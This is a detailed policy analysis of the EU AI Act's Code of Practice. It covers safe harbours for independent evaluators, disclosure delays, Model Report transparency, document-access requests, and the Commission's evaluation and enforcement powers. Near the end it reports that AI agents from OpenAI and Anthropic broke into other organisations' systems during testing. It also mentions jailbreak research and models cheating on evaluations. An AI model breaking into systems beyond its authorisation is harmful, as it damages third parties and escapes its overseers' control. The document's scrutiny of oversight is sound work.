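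The exception to the 30-day limit could cause more trouble. A developer can ask for more time if this is "exceptionally necessary", for instance because publication would materially increase the systemic risk. It might say that it needs more than two months to repair a flaw and that a paper published before then would teach people how to get past its filters. This could well be true, but a developer could say much the same about almost any serious flaw in its safeguards. Its case for delay is therefore strongest for the findings the public has most reason to know about. The Code sets no maximum length for the extension and appoints no one to settle disputes about it.

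Partial publication would often be enough. The team could report on 25 October that the filters fail and how often, and withhold the method until the repair is ready. Customers would know not to rely on the filters, and attackers would learn relatively little. If a developer objected even to this, its claim to be worried only about misuse would be harder to believe.

The safe harbour also binds only the developer, so it does not stop a prosecutor from bringing a case under computer-crime law, or another company from suing if a test reaches its systems. It is unclear whether the safe harbour covers an evaluator whose next application the developer rejects. The rejection may be retaliation, but the developer can say that better candidates applied.

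### Testing with an ordinary account

Most researchers who test a released model simply pay for access to it. If one of them found the same flaw in September, she would be in a much weaker position than the university team.

The Code's promise covers "the independent external evaluators", in a passage about people the developer has selected. The natural reading is that it excludes a researcher the developer did not select. Such a researcher could argue that the glossary defines "independent external" by lack of ties to the developer, without mentioning selection, and that the Code includes an instruction to interpret it in light of its purpose. Relying on that argument would be unwise until the AI Office supports it.

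An independent researcher also has to obey the company's terms of use, and a careful safety test can look like misuse. Someone checking a filter may send it thousands of forbidden requests, as an attacker might. Anthropic says that it takes action whenever an organisation's requests reach its thresholds for violations, and that people on its research programme get no exemption. It also recommends that large research groups share a single account, so one member's tests could lead to action against the whole group.

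If the company suspends the researcher's account, she cannot repeat the test or check whether a fix works. Without access to the version of the model with fewer safeguards, she may also be unable to tell whether the model is refusing to answer or doesn't know the answer.

Anthropic offers researchers two ways round the problem. Those who already work closely with an employee can ask that person to seek an exemption for them. This is practical because the employee knows the researcher, but it favours people with connections at the company. Researchers who study jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safeguards) can apply to a bug bounty programme, which rewards people who report flaws.

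The Code lists bug bounties, a familiar tool in computer security, among the methods a developer should consider for monitoring a released model. They suit flaws that a company can recognise and repair, such as a filter that fails, but they suit other problems less well. A chatbot that encourages a user's delusions may not have what a security team would call a vulnerability, and a model's slightly worse career advice for women may be detectable only across thousands of conversations. A researcher who reports such a pattern needs a company team willing to treat it as a flaw. The Code also suggests anonymous reporting channels and regular talks with affected groups, which could help, but a developer must consider these examples and need not adopt them all.

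### The proposals behind the safe harbour

Researchers had asked for wider protection before the drafters wrote the Code. In 2023 the Hacking Policy Council, a group concerned with the law on security research, wanted governments to "clarify and extend legal protections for independent AI red teaming". In the same period, AI Village held events where large groups looked for weaknesses in generative models. Markus Anderljung and colleagues also called that year for more outside scrutiny of the most advanced models. Anderljung later became a vice-chair of one of the working groups that wrote the Code's safety chapter.

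*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) called on AI companies to promise voluntarily not to sue good-faith researchers (a legal safe harbour) or suspend their accounts (a technical safe harbour). The paper describes free credits and open applications for testing before release as "useful first steps", but argues that protection leaves researchers less dependent on the companies. It calls the technical safe harbour a precondition for wider participation. That seems right, because earlier, deeper or cheaper access is of little use to researchers if the company closes their account halfway through a study.

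The Code rules out both legal and technical retaliation, and adds to this proposal a time limit on delays to publication. But it gives this protection most clearly to evaluators chosen by the developer, whereas the 2024 paper covered independent research generally. Anthropic's research programme offers free credits and open applications but, for most participants, no technical safe harbour. OpenAI says in its governance framework that it maintains vulnerability disclosure programmes. It mentions them as a way to check its security controls, but security is only part of what outside researchers study.

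A wider safe harbour would be open to abuse. If a company promised never to suspend anyone who claimed to be doing research, criminals would make the same claim. The company would have to check who was telling the truth, perhaps by asking researchers to register first or by looking at how they handled the results. Requiring registration would be less of a burden than selecting researchers, because the company would not have to judge whether the research was worth doing.

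### Who checks the developer's choices?

The developer has a reasonable claim to choose who gets the version with the fewest safeguards, because a careless or dishonest evaluator could do real damage with it and no company can properly examine thousands of applicants in a week. These reasons are much weaker for the public version, which anyone can already pay to use. To admit another evaluator to that version, the developer mainly has to provide computing time and promise not to retaliate.

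"Adequate" leaves the developer a lot of discretion in both cases. Suppose each evaluator has a 20% chance of finding a particular flaw. If they work independently, two evaluators have a 36% chance of finding it, while ten have an 89% chance. The true gain would be smaller because teams often use similar methods, but ten evaluators would still provide much more scrutiny than two, and a developer could call either number adequate. Smaller companies can ask the AI Office for help with providing access, so a lack of staff does not fully excuse limited access.

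The measure also sets no deadline for access to begin. If a company takes four months to choose its evaluators and releases a new best model every six months, the evaluators will spend much of their time on a model that is about to be replaced.

The Code gives researchers no way to appeal if a developer rejects them. The developer's Model Report must describe the access evaluators had before release but not afterwards, so it need not mention the rejection. The developer must, however, record key decisions in its risk assessment and show these records to the AI Office on request. The researcher's best option is therefore to write to the AI Office and hope it asks for the records. This could work if several people complained about the same company, since a pattern of rejecting critics would be easier to see than one unfair decision.

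The AI Office could make selection less dependent on the developer, without changing the Code, by vetting the members of its existing Network of Evaluators. According to the European Commission, these are people and organisations who agreed to join when they took part in workshops in December 2024 or April 2025. Attending a workshop does not prove that someone can be trusted with a dangerous model, but if the AI Office had vetted the members, a developer would find it harder to justify repeatedly rejecting them.

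Developers that have not signed the safety chapter have made none of these promises, though the Commission could consider outside testing when judging whether their alternative methods are adequate.

### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models are an exception, because nobody needs the developer's permission to test them. A researcher who downloads the weights has no account for the company to close, and the company cannot see her tests. She can fine-tune the model, remove its refusals and study its internal calculations, which is far more than Measure 3.5 guarantees. Other researchers can repeat her work on the same model years later, whereas a company can change or withdraw a model that runs on its servers.

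Under the Code, developers can give evaluators access to a model by publishing its weights. Publishing only the ordinary version may not be enough if the developer also has an unpublished version without refusals, because the measure calls for access to the version with the fewest safeguards.

Testing a large open model costs money. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes, so it needs at least seven processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to load. A university may be able to rent these for a few weeks, but a journalist probably cannot. The licence may also restrict how people use the model.

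Findings from open-weight models do not always apply to the products most people use, because a company that runs its own chatbot can add filters, a system prompt and monitoring that are not in the weights. A researcher who gets an open model to help with hacking learns little about whether another company's filters would prevent this. She may have found a method worth trying on that company's product, but she needs access to the product to try it.

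Disclosure also works differently for models that people can download. A developer that hosts its own model can use the 30 business days to repair a flaw for every user at once, but it cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded. Some delay is still useful because the developer can warn companies that run the model and improve the next version, though waiting longer will not fix the old copies. The researcher has to weigh the benefit of warning people against the risk of teaching a method that will keep working.

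DeepSeek and Alibaba have not signed the Code, and both have published the weights of many of their models. Researchers can therefore examine those models more thoroughly than a closed model from Anthropic or OpenAI, which have signed. But if DeepSeek or Alibaba keeps its next model closed, researchers will have to study it through an ordinary account, under its terms of use.

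## What outsiders can read of a developer's risk assessment

Under the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a developer that has signed the chapter gives its fullest account of a model's risks in the Model Report. The AI Office receives this report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. The public gets at most a summary, and for some models nothing.

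### What the Model Report contains

Measures 7.1 to 7.5 set out the contents:

- **The model (7.1):** its design, abilities and training, how people use it, which versions exist, and the principles and system prompt that should guide its behaviour.
- **The decision (7.2):** why the developer considers the risks acceptable, what would undermine that judgement, and whether outside evaluators influenced it.
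- **The assessment (7.3):** how the developer identified risks, its estimates and assumptions, all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, the safeguards and their limitations, and its plans for the model over the next six months.
- **Outside reports (7.4):** any available reports from external evaluators and security reviewers, with the reasons for choosing those evaluators or for having none.
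- **Wider changes (7.5):** developments that affect risk more generally, such as a much more efficient way to train models.

The material on testing would be most useful for checking the developer's conclusions. For each relevant evaluation, the developer explains how it ran and scored the test and elicited the model's abilities. It compares the scores with human performance where it can. It also describes the access and resources it gave its own testers and the outside evaluators.

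The developer must attach at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, along with any other record of the model's behaviour that materially affects the understanding of a risk. Under the Code, the samples are meant to "facilitate independent interpretation" of the results, but the AI Office is the only body the developer must give them to.

A developer must send its report to the AI Office by the day it releases the model, but can send it up to 15 business days late if the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith. In the meantime, the developer provides an interim report with its reasons for going ahead and any wider changes. The interim report need not include the evaluation results, so people could use a model for three weeks before the AI Office sees them.

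For its most capable models, the developer updates the report at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model's abilities and behaviour have not changed. It also keeps a more detailed description of its evaluations for at least ten years after release, and gives this description to the AI Office only on request.

### What the public summary can leave out

Under Measure 10.2, a signatory publishes a summary of the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". A developer could read this narrowly and publish only when outsiders need to act, for instance when hospitals must prepare for a new kind of cyberattack. On a broader reading, a summary is nearly always necessary because outside scrutiny helps people assess any systemic risk. The broader reading fits the Code's purpose better, but the developer is the first to decide whether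 a summary is necessary.

The summary must include "high-level descriptions" of the results and the safeguards. In the earlier example of 100 hacking tasks, the developer could write that its model "remained below our cyber tier" without giving the 30% score or mentioning that the testers used a plain prompt and no tools. The developer can also remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

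| Item in the Model Report | Must the summary include it? | Why an outsider would want it |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation results | In general terms | To compare the model with others |
| Elicitation, scoring and number of attempts | No | To tell a weak model from a weak test |
| Random samples | No | To see whether the model failed, refused or cheated |
| How the developer identified risks | No | To notice a risk it overlooked |
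| Safeguards and their limitations | Safeguards in general terms | To judge how much the release depends on them |
| Outside evaluators' access | No | To judge how much a reassuring test is worth |

If a model is similarly safe to or safer than a reference model, the developer doesn't have to publish a summary. It must give the AI Office a justification for the comparison, but outsiders may see neither the justification nor any sign that the developer relied on the exemption.

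The Digital Services Act (DSA) is stricter about publication than Measure 10.2. The largest platforms must publish their risk assessment reports within three months of receiving an independent audit report. They can redact confidential information but must give the Commission their reasons, which it assesses. Measure 10.2 sets no deadline for the summary and does not require the developer to justify each removal. The AI Office could still object, since it can compare the summary with the full report.

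### What developers publish by choice

Developers also publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities, tests and safeguards. A system card can contain more than the Code requires in a summary, and a developer could use one as its summary because the Code prescribes no format. OpenAI has published a summary of its safety framework, but no developer seems to have published a document labelled as the summary of a Model Report. This makes it hard to tell which documents developers publish to comply with Measure 10.2 and which they publish voluntarily.

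*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang et al., 2025) matches companies' public documents to each safety measure in the Code's third draft. Such a comparison can show that a measure has a precedent in the industry, but not that a company followed its usual practice for a particular model, which the Model Report should establish.

Voluntary publications fill some of the gaps in the table. For example, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described their elicitation. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol also showed how much the scoring rules mattered, which the public would probably not have learned from a high-level summary.

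To repeat a developer's test, a researcher needs the same tasks, tools, scoring rules and version of the model. OpenAI did not specify which tests used versions of GPT-5 without refusals, so a researcher with an ordinary account would not know which results she might be able to reproduce. Results are easiest to check when they come from a public set of questions run on the public model. If the questions are private or the version is unreleased, she needs the developer's help.

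Suppose a developer reports that its model solved 55 of 100 public hacking tasks, but a researcher who runs the same tasks finds that it solves 40. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. The developer may have made a mistake or used better tools, its filters may have blocked some of the researcher's requests, or the model may have changed since the developer tested it. The full test records would probably show the cause, and even five samples from them might show which tools the developer used.

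The *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* requires signatories to publish contact details so that the AI Office and companies that build products on a model can request its documentation. OpenAI has an online form for such requests, *Submit an EU AI Act inquiry*. An independent researcher could try the form, but the chapter gives her no right to an answer. The documentation is also separate from the Model Report, so even a successful request would not give her the full risk assessment.

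### What Article 78 protects

The AI Office must handle Model Reports in line with Article 78 of the AI Act, which requires authorities to protect confidential information, including trade secrets. Gauci (2025), in *Secrecy Without Oversight*, argues that Article 78 favours companies. In his view, they can claim secrecy with little evidence, while authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" to assess risk. He proposes giving companies 30 days to substantiate a claim, after which the authority would see the material in a secure setting.

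This criticism is less relevant to the AI Office's access to Model Reports, because signatories have already agreed to send them unredacted. Gauci's other complaint matters more here. He argues that the Act does not properly distinguish between publishing information and showing it to a regulator in confidence. Even good reasons for keeping a document from competitors do not justify withholding it from an authority bound to secrecy.

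A document that the AI Office received in confidence can still contain information that isn't secret. If a developer has already published a test score in its system card, for example, the same score in the Model Report can hardly be confidential.

### Asking the Commission for a Model Report

Regulation 1049/2001 gives the public a right of access to documents that EU institutions have drawn up or received. The law should therefore cover a Model Report held by the AI Office. It would not cover the developer's more detailed records, unless the AI Office had already asked for them.

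Privacy International's *How New EU Access to Documents Rules Can Reduce Transparency* explains that the Commission's December 2024 rules limit document requests to EU citizens, people living in the EU and organisations registered there. A researcher at an American university might therefore need a European colleague to apply.

The Commission has 15 working days to reply and can extend this by another 15. It can refuse if disclosure would harm, for example, public security, a company's commercial interests or an investigation. The applicant can then ask it to reconsider. If it refuses again, the applicant can go to court or complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration.

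The Commission normally has to examine a requested document and release any parts that no exception covers. For some types of document, however, including files on mergers and state aid, the EU courts allow a general presumption of non-disclosure, so the Commission can refuse without examining the particular document. The applicant then has to rebut the presumption, or show an overriding public interest, without having read the document.

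No request for a Model Report, or ruling on such a request, seems to be public. The closest precedent concerns the first risk assessment report by the social media platform X under the DSA. A journalist asked the Commission for the report on 26 September 2023, twelve days after the Commission had received it. The Commission refused in November, citing X's commercial interests. In December it opened an investigation into X, partly because the report suggested that the platform had not properly assessed certain risks. It then cited the investigation as a further reason to withhold the report.

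The European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* reports that the Commission compared its DSA investigations to competition cases, in which outsiders have no right to see the file. The Commission also argued that disclosure would damage trust and make companies reluctant to cooperate, and that public reactions could interfere with the audit.

X published a redacted version in November 2024, on the last day the law allowed, and the journalist complained that "key parts" were missing. The Ombudsman recommended that the Commission examine the full report and release as much as possible, including parts X had redacted. The Commission declined. In her *Decision on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* (2026), issued on 7 May, the Ombudsman confirmed a finding of maladministration. She rejected the Commission's argument that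 the journalist's interest in scrutinising X was private, and noted that platforms must cooperate whether or not they trust the Commission, because it can fine them.

The decision only partly helps someone who wants a Model Report, because the Ombudsman relied heavily on the DSA's requirement that platforms publish their risk reports. She reasoned that a document meant for publication could not be confidential throughout. The AI Act does not require developers to publish Model Reports, and the Code requires only a summary.

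The Commission could also point to its own procedural rules for general-purpose models. In proceedings that may lead to a fine, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives only the accused developer a right of access to the file, and the Commission still protects other companies' secrets. This resembles the competition procedures for which the courts accept a presumption. But a Model Report normally reaches the AI Office through routine supervision, before any such proceedings, so the comparison with a competition file is weaker unless the Commission has opened a case.

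The applicant could reasonably argue from the Code itself. Measure 7.7 allows a developer to give the AI Office its Model Report through "a publicly accessible link", so the drafters evidently thought a developer could publish the whole document. That is difficult to reconcile with a presumption that all of it is confidential. A request for the section on how the developer identified risks would also threaten fewer commercial interests than a request for the model's architecture. The applicant would still need the Commission to look at the report itself rather than refuse access to Model Reports as a category.

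According to Privacy International, the Commission's December 2024 rules list procedures under the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act as presumptively confidential, although no court had recognised such a presumption under either law. The group also cites internal guidance under which the Commission refuses access to some other types of document without assessing them individually, even where the courts have not approved a presumption. The Commission could treat documents under the AI Act the same way until a court stopped it.

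The Commission's handling of other DSA reports suggests that it takes a broad view of commercial interests. *Wikipedia DSA risk assessment*, a request published on AsktheEU, shows that in October 2024 the Commission withheld two of Wikipedia's risk reports to protect commercial interests, although a non-profit runs the site. The applicant asked for a review.

Even a successful request might take too long to be useful. The X case lasted 31 months from the journalist's request to the Ombudsman's final decision, and the Commission still had not agreed to examine the report for release. In that time, a developer could have updated the Model Report for a leading model five times or replaced the model.

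The Commission was also late in answering a simpler request about the Code. In December 2025 a researcher asked for documents on how the Code had been drafted, including feedback on its early versions. According to the correspondence on AsktheEU, a website where people publish requests for EU documents, the Commission extended its deadline to 29 January 2026 and then missed it. On 10 February it asked him to limit the request to 15 documents. He replied that this would be too few for his research, since there were about 1,000 feedback forms alone. The Commission later sent him several sets of attachments. A request for a single Model Report would not involve so many documents, but it would raise much harder questions about confidentiality.

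### Reasons for secrecy, and possible answers

Developers have real trade secrets to protect. A Model Report describes how the company trained its model and what it plans to do over the next six months, information that would help competitors. But the company can remove this material and still publish most of its test results. A score on a hacking test, with the number of attempts and the tools used, gives a competitor little help in building a better model.

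In *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a credit-scoring company had refused to explain an automated decision to the person it affected. The EU's Court of Justice held that a company cannot settle such a dispute simply by claiming a trade secret, and that an authority or court must weigh the competing interests. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) applies this idea to the Act's transparency rules. This approach would suit Model Reports well, because the AI Office already has the unredacted text and could check whether a removal was justified. But the ruling does not give researchers a right to the reports, because the person in that case was using data protection law to get information about themselves.

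Some details are dangerous whoever reads them. Sample answers from a biological weapons test may contain usable instructions, and a list of a filter's weaknesses would help people get past it. The developer can release that list once it has repaired the filter, but instructions for making a pathogen will be just as dangerous a year later. The developer could still publish how many answers its experts judged useful and how they reached that judgement.

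Publishing a test can also spoil it. If the questions appear online, they may end up in the training data of later models, which could then score well by reproducing memorized answers. Developers can avoid this by publishing the method and a few examples, then releasing the full set once they have replaced it. This concern does not justify withholding the score, the number of attempts or how the testers treated cheating.

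The Commission's argument about trust may be stronger for the Code than it was for the DSA. A developer that expected the public to read its Model Report could withdraw from the Code, though its legal duties would remain. It could also stay and write less, and the AI Office could learn less from a cautious report written by lawyers than from a candid, confidential one.

The public, on the other hand, has an interest in knowing about the risks it is exposed to. One applicant, in AsktheEU's *X's DSA risk assessment*, compared the platform's report to health inspectors' reports on restaurants. The comparison is imperfect because X wrote its own report, as developers write their Model Reports. If anything, a company's account of its own safety needs more outside scrutiny than an inspector's report.

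A secure reading room would let some outsiders examine material that is too sensitive to publish. Gauci proposes secure facilities where technical experts could inspect AI systems under strict confidentiality rules, citing similar arrangements for financial trading algorithms. The Commission's procedural rules already allow something similar when a developer faces a fine. The developer's outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can read the unredacted file electronically or at the Commission's premises. The Commission must know their names in advance, and they may not share the contents, even with the developer that hired them.

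Independent researchers cannot use this arrangement, but it shows that the Commission can let selected outsiders read confidential documents under strict conditions. Research would need different conditions, because scientists who could never report their conclusions would have little reason to visit. They might, for instance, be allowed to report that a model had cheated in two of the five samples from a cyber test, without publishing the samples or revealing how the test worked.

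## The Commission's own evaluations and the experts it appoints

Under the AI Act, the European Commission can get deeper access to a model than the Code provides to outside evaluators, and it does not need the developer's agreement. Independent scientists can take part in the Commission's evaluations only if the Commission appoints them.

### From an alert to a fine

Five articles of the AI Act set out what the Commission can do about general-purpose AI models. The AI Office carries out much of this work on the Commission's behalf.

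| Article | What triggers it | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| 90: alert | The scientific panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, or that it meets the criteria for systemic risk | Any of the steps below, or designation as a systemic-risk model |
| 91: request for information | The Commission wants to check compliance, or the panel needs information for its work | The developer must supply documents and answers by a deadline |
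| 92: evaluation | The information is insufficient to judge compliance, or the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk | The AI Office or appointed experts test the model |
| 93: measures | The developer is not complying, or an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk | The developer must comply, add safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
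| 101: fine | The developer has, intentionally or negligently, broken the rules, given false or incomplete answers, refused access or ignored a required measure | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Commission does not have to follow these steps in order. It can request information without an alert, and it can fine a developer for ignoring the request without testing the model. The European Commission's *Article 92* text requires the AI Office to consult the AI Board before an evaluation. The AI Office may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about internal tests and safeguards before it asks for access.

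An alert needs a simple majority of the panel, which is 31 votes if all 60 members take part. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, the alert must include the developer's contact details, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission may then act but does not have to. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a developer if a third of the panel's members support doing so. No alert seems to have become public.

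The second ground for an evaluation, investigating a systemic risk, allows the AI Office to examine risks that a developer has left out, because Article 92 does not limit it to the developer's list. If a developer had decided not to assess how its chatbot affects the mental health of heavy users, the AI Office could still test for this, as long as it considered the risk systemic. It would face the same argument about whether the risk is "specific" to high-impact capabilities, but the developer would no longer make the first judgement.

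Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The Commission has five years after the conduct ends to impose a fine. Each formal step, such as a request for information, restarts that period, normally up to a limit of ten years. A researcher who discovers a problem long after a model's release may still be able to provide evidence for a case.

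In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. It can do this only if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers, and the evidence suggests at first sight that the developer has broken the law.

Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects orders to make changes to be more common than large fines in the first year of enforcement. He bases this on how the EU's data protection and cybersecurity laws began, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*.

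### How deep the access can go

Article 92 mentions access through an API, source code and "further appropriate technical means and tools", without explaining what else this covers. The European Commission filled in the details in Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, which took effect on 10 August 2026. Its decision requesting access can cover:

- the model's weights and source code;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
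- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while someone is using it;
- every level of access that the developer gives its own employees.

The last item makes it difficult for a developer to argue that a tool its own staff use every day is too sensitive for the Commission. Together, these powers allow at least as much access as the white-box access that Charnock and colleagues describe as their highest level. The Commission cannot automatically demand all of this access, however, because the access must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation. A test of whether a public chatbot gives dangerous advice might need only the chatbot and a version without safeguards.

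The decision sets a deadline for access and can specify how fast the model must respond and how many requests it must handle. Without such requirements, a developer could technically comply but make the test impractical. At one answer a minute, 10,000 questions would take almost a week. The developer must also remove technical or other constraints that would materially impede the evaluation, such as an automatic ban on accounts that send many forbidden requests.

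The Commission can require the developer to switch off any logging that could track the Commission's access, to the extent necessary to protect the evaluation. This keeps the developer from tuning the model to the test questions, and gives the Commission stronger protection than outside evaluators get when they test a released model under the Code.

Switching off the logs also makes theft harder to detect. Hurel and colleagues recommend that developers log evaluators' sessions for this reason, and someone who can copy a model's weights could do more damage than an ordinary tester. The regulation deals with this risk partly by requiring the Commission to check experts' security arrangements before appointing them. That is sensible, but it favours established organisations over a lone academic with a good idea for a test.

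### Who can be appointed

The Commission can publish an open call for experts, draw on a standing list created through such a call, appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or buy the work through public procurement. The AI Office has already used a tender to seek technical help with AI safety, including the evaluation of AI agents, according to the European Commission.

The panel is the most visible group of candidates. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the panel's 60 members on 1 June. They serve in a personal capacity for two-year terms, which the Commission can renew. Most work in academia, according to the Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page, which also publishes their declarations of interest. The list in Corriere Comunicazioni's *AI Act, enforcement affidato agli esperti* includes Yoshua Bengio and Matthias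 Samwald, who chaired working groups on the Code, and Hjalmar Wijk, one of the METR researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident.

When the Commission appoints an expert to evaluate a model, it must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer. It must also consider any contracts the expert has had with any developer over at least the previous 12 months, and any earlier evaluations the expert has done for the Commission. The regulation does not specify whether those earlier evaluations count for or against a candidate.

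The Commission has to weigh these factors, but none of them automatically excludes anyone. If it wanted Wijk to evaluate an OpenAI model, it would have to take METR's agreements with OpenAI seriously, but it could decide that his knowledge of OpenAI's systems mattered more. The decision would be easier if METR had never worked with the company being evaluated, although METR's agreements with other developers would still count.

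The developer can object to an expert but has no veto. The Commission may end the appointment because of an objection only if the developer proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert fails the legal criteria, and even then the Commission may keep the expert. An expert appointed by the Commission therefore need not worry that the company will refuse access next time, though one who wants more work from the Commission has a reason to please it.

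### What changed after the draft

Several of these rules were already in a draft the Commission published in March 2026. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) is the Future of Life Institute's response to that draft. Risto Uuk, the institute's head of European policy, supported the broad access, the power to stop logging and the interim measures, all of which are in the final text. He also made seven recommendations.

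| What the institute recommended | What the final regulation contains |
|---|---|
| Stricter rules on experts' independence | Declarations of interest and grounds for ending an appointment, but no fixed exclusion periods |
| Interim measures that clearly cover models already on sale, and remain available after proceedings open | No explicit mention of models already on sale; measures still come before proceedings |
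| Confidentiality for companies that complain about a developer | No explicit protection for a complainant's identity |
| Grounds and limits for periodic penalty payments, which build up until a company complies | A mention of such payments, without grounds or amounts |
| Published summaries of evaluations, and a formal way for researchers and civil society to submit evidence | Neither |
| Evaluation periods suited to the model's complexity and risk | No rule on how long an evaluation should last |
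| Access to versions with and without safeguards | No explicit rule, though employee-level access should normally cover both |

The institute got part of what it wanted on independence. Uuk had criticised the draft for not requiring experts to declare conflicts of interest, and the final version requires this. He had also pointed out that the European Medicines Agency bars experts who worked in the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years, and that the draft overlooked ties such as research funding and free computing access. The final list of factors does not name these ties, though the Commission could treat some of them as shared resources.

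Uuk wanted to delay strict exclusions because few people have the necessary skills and many of them have worked for developers. Under his proposal, experts could have joined directly from industry until 2 August 2028, as long as they had no current ties. After that, a conflict of interest with any developer in the previous 12 months would have disqualified a candidate. The regulation includes neither rule, so the Commission will decide case by case.

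The regulation also has no rule about the jobs that the Commission's experts take later. Uuk proposed banning experts from working for a developer for 12 months after an appointment, since an expert who hopes for a job there may evaluate its model too leniently. If a developer facing a fine hires outside lawyers or technical experts to read the unredacted file, those people must tell the Commission if they take a job with that developer or a competitor within three years of the investigation. The Commission's own evaluators have no such duty, even though they may have seen the model's weights.

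The recommendation on publication and evidence was the most important for independent researchers. Uuk noted that third parties can submit observations in EU competition cases, and he wanted something similar for the Commission's AI evaluations. The regulation does not prevent the Commission from publishing a summary without trade secrets, or from reading what researchers send it. But the Commission has no duty to do either, so a researcher may not even learn that an evaluation took place.

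### What a researcher can do, and which channels are closed

Researchers who want to evaluate models for the Commission can answer a call for experts or bid for a contract. The work could give them access that no university could otherwise obtain. But Article 78 would require them to protect confidential information, so they could not base an open research paper on it.

New members probably cannot join the panel before 2028, when the current terms end, unless a seat becomes vacant. Seats were also hard to get the first time. Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, reported in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025) that hundreds of people had applied, but that member states had insisted on national quotas. Experts from the EU and four associated countries were to fill 80% of the seats, or 48 of the 60, which left 12 for the rest of the world. Zenner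 feared that quotas would produce a panel of generalists, and he argued for appointing people who had tested advanced models outside the leading companies. Wijk's appointment suggests that the panel includes at least some of them.

Researchers can also send evidence to the panel's members, whose names are public. An alert must include facts and reasons, so a submission is more useful if it states which model and version the researcher tested, what happened, how often, and why the harm could spread across the EU. She does not need to prove everything herself. For example, if she finds that a model becomes much more likely to help with cyberattacks after many rounds of conversation, the panel could ask the Commission to obtain the developer's internal tests of long conversations. But the members have signed confidentiality declarations, so they may be unable to tell her what resulted from her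 submission.

The AI Office has three official channels for reporting problems, and none is designed for her. Help Net Security describes how they work:

- **The complaints tool** is open to individuals and organisations, but it excludes the duties of general-purpose model developers under Articles 53 to 55, including risk assessment.
- **The downstream channel** covers exactly those duties, but it is for companies that build AI systems on someone else's model.
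- **The whistleblower tool** is for people with a professional connection to a developer, such as engineers, contractors and compliance staff. It is the only one of the three that allows anonymous reports.

A university group that offers the public a free tool built on the model might qualify for the downstream channel, because the Act's definition of a provider does not require charging for the product. The group would have to explain why it qualified, and the AI Office might reject a tool built only to make a complaint. A researcher could also pass her findings to a company that uses the model, which could then complain. The company might be reluctant because it depends on the developer and cannot complain anonymously.

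Evaluators hired by a developer may be able to use the whistleblower tool as contractors, to report a problem that the company had kept out of their published findings. An independent researcher with the same concern can only write to the AI Office informally. The Commission must let a downstream complainant comment before it closes proceedings that began with the complaint, but the researcher would not have that right.

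### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Its author, Andreas Mätzler, is a lawyer whose firm represents developers, and he describes his own dealings with the AI Office. Mondaq's date of 29 August cannot be right, because Borak (2026) reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The later date probably comes from a LinkedIn post by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, which Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* places on the weekend of 29 and 30 August.

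The Commission said it had contacted more than 30 companies. Virkkunen later said that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions on safety and about 20 on copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. She confirmed that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and companies from China.

Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* reports that, on safety, the Commission asked what access developers had given external evaluators and what they had done about the evaluators' recommendations. It also asked about protection against theft and monitoring after release. The question on recommendations is useful because evaluators cannot veto a release under the Code. According to Virkkunen, the Commission's requests came with guidance on how to carry out external evaluations.

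In Lisbon in November, Virkkunen described using external experts to test very capable models as an obligation under the AI Act, as ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported. Article 55 does not explicitly require this. She may have been summarising the Code, or the AI Office may have concluded that an evaluation cannot meet the "state of the art" without external experts. If the AI Office has concluded this, companies that have not signed the Code, such as Meta, would need a good explanation for relying only on their own staff.

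The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which could mislead a developer. According to Mondaq, companies need not answer a "simple" request under the separate procedure for certain AI systems. But for general-purpose models, Article 101 allows fines for ignoring a request.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over incidents that summer in which their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems during testing. According to Constantin's (2026) summary of that report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, the companies had voluntarily provided documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient.

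On 6 November, the AI Office asked both companies more specific questions. Virkkunen told ECO that the office wanted to know how many incidents had occurred and which had taken place in Europe. The companies had reported incidents, as the law requires, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture. The companies answered on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*.

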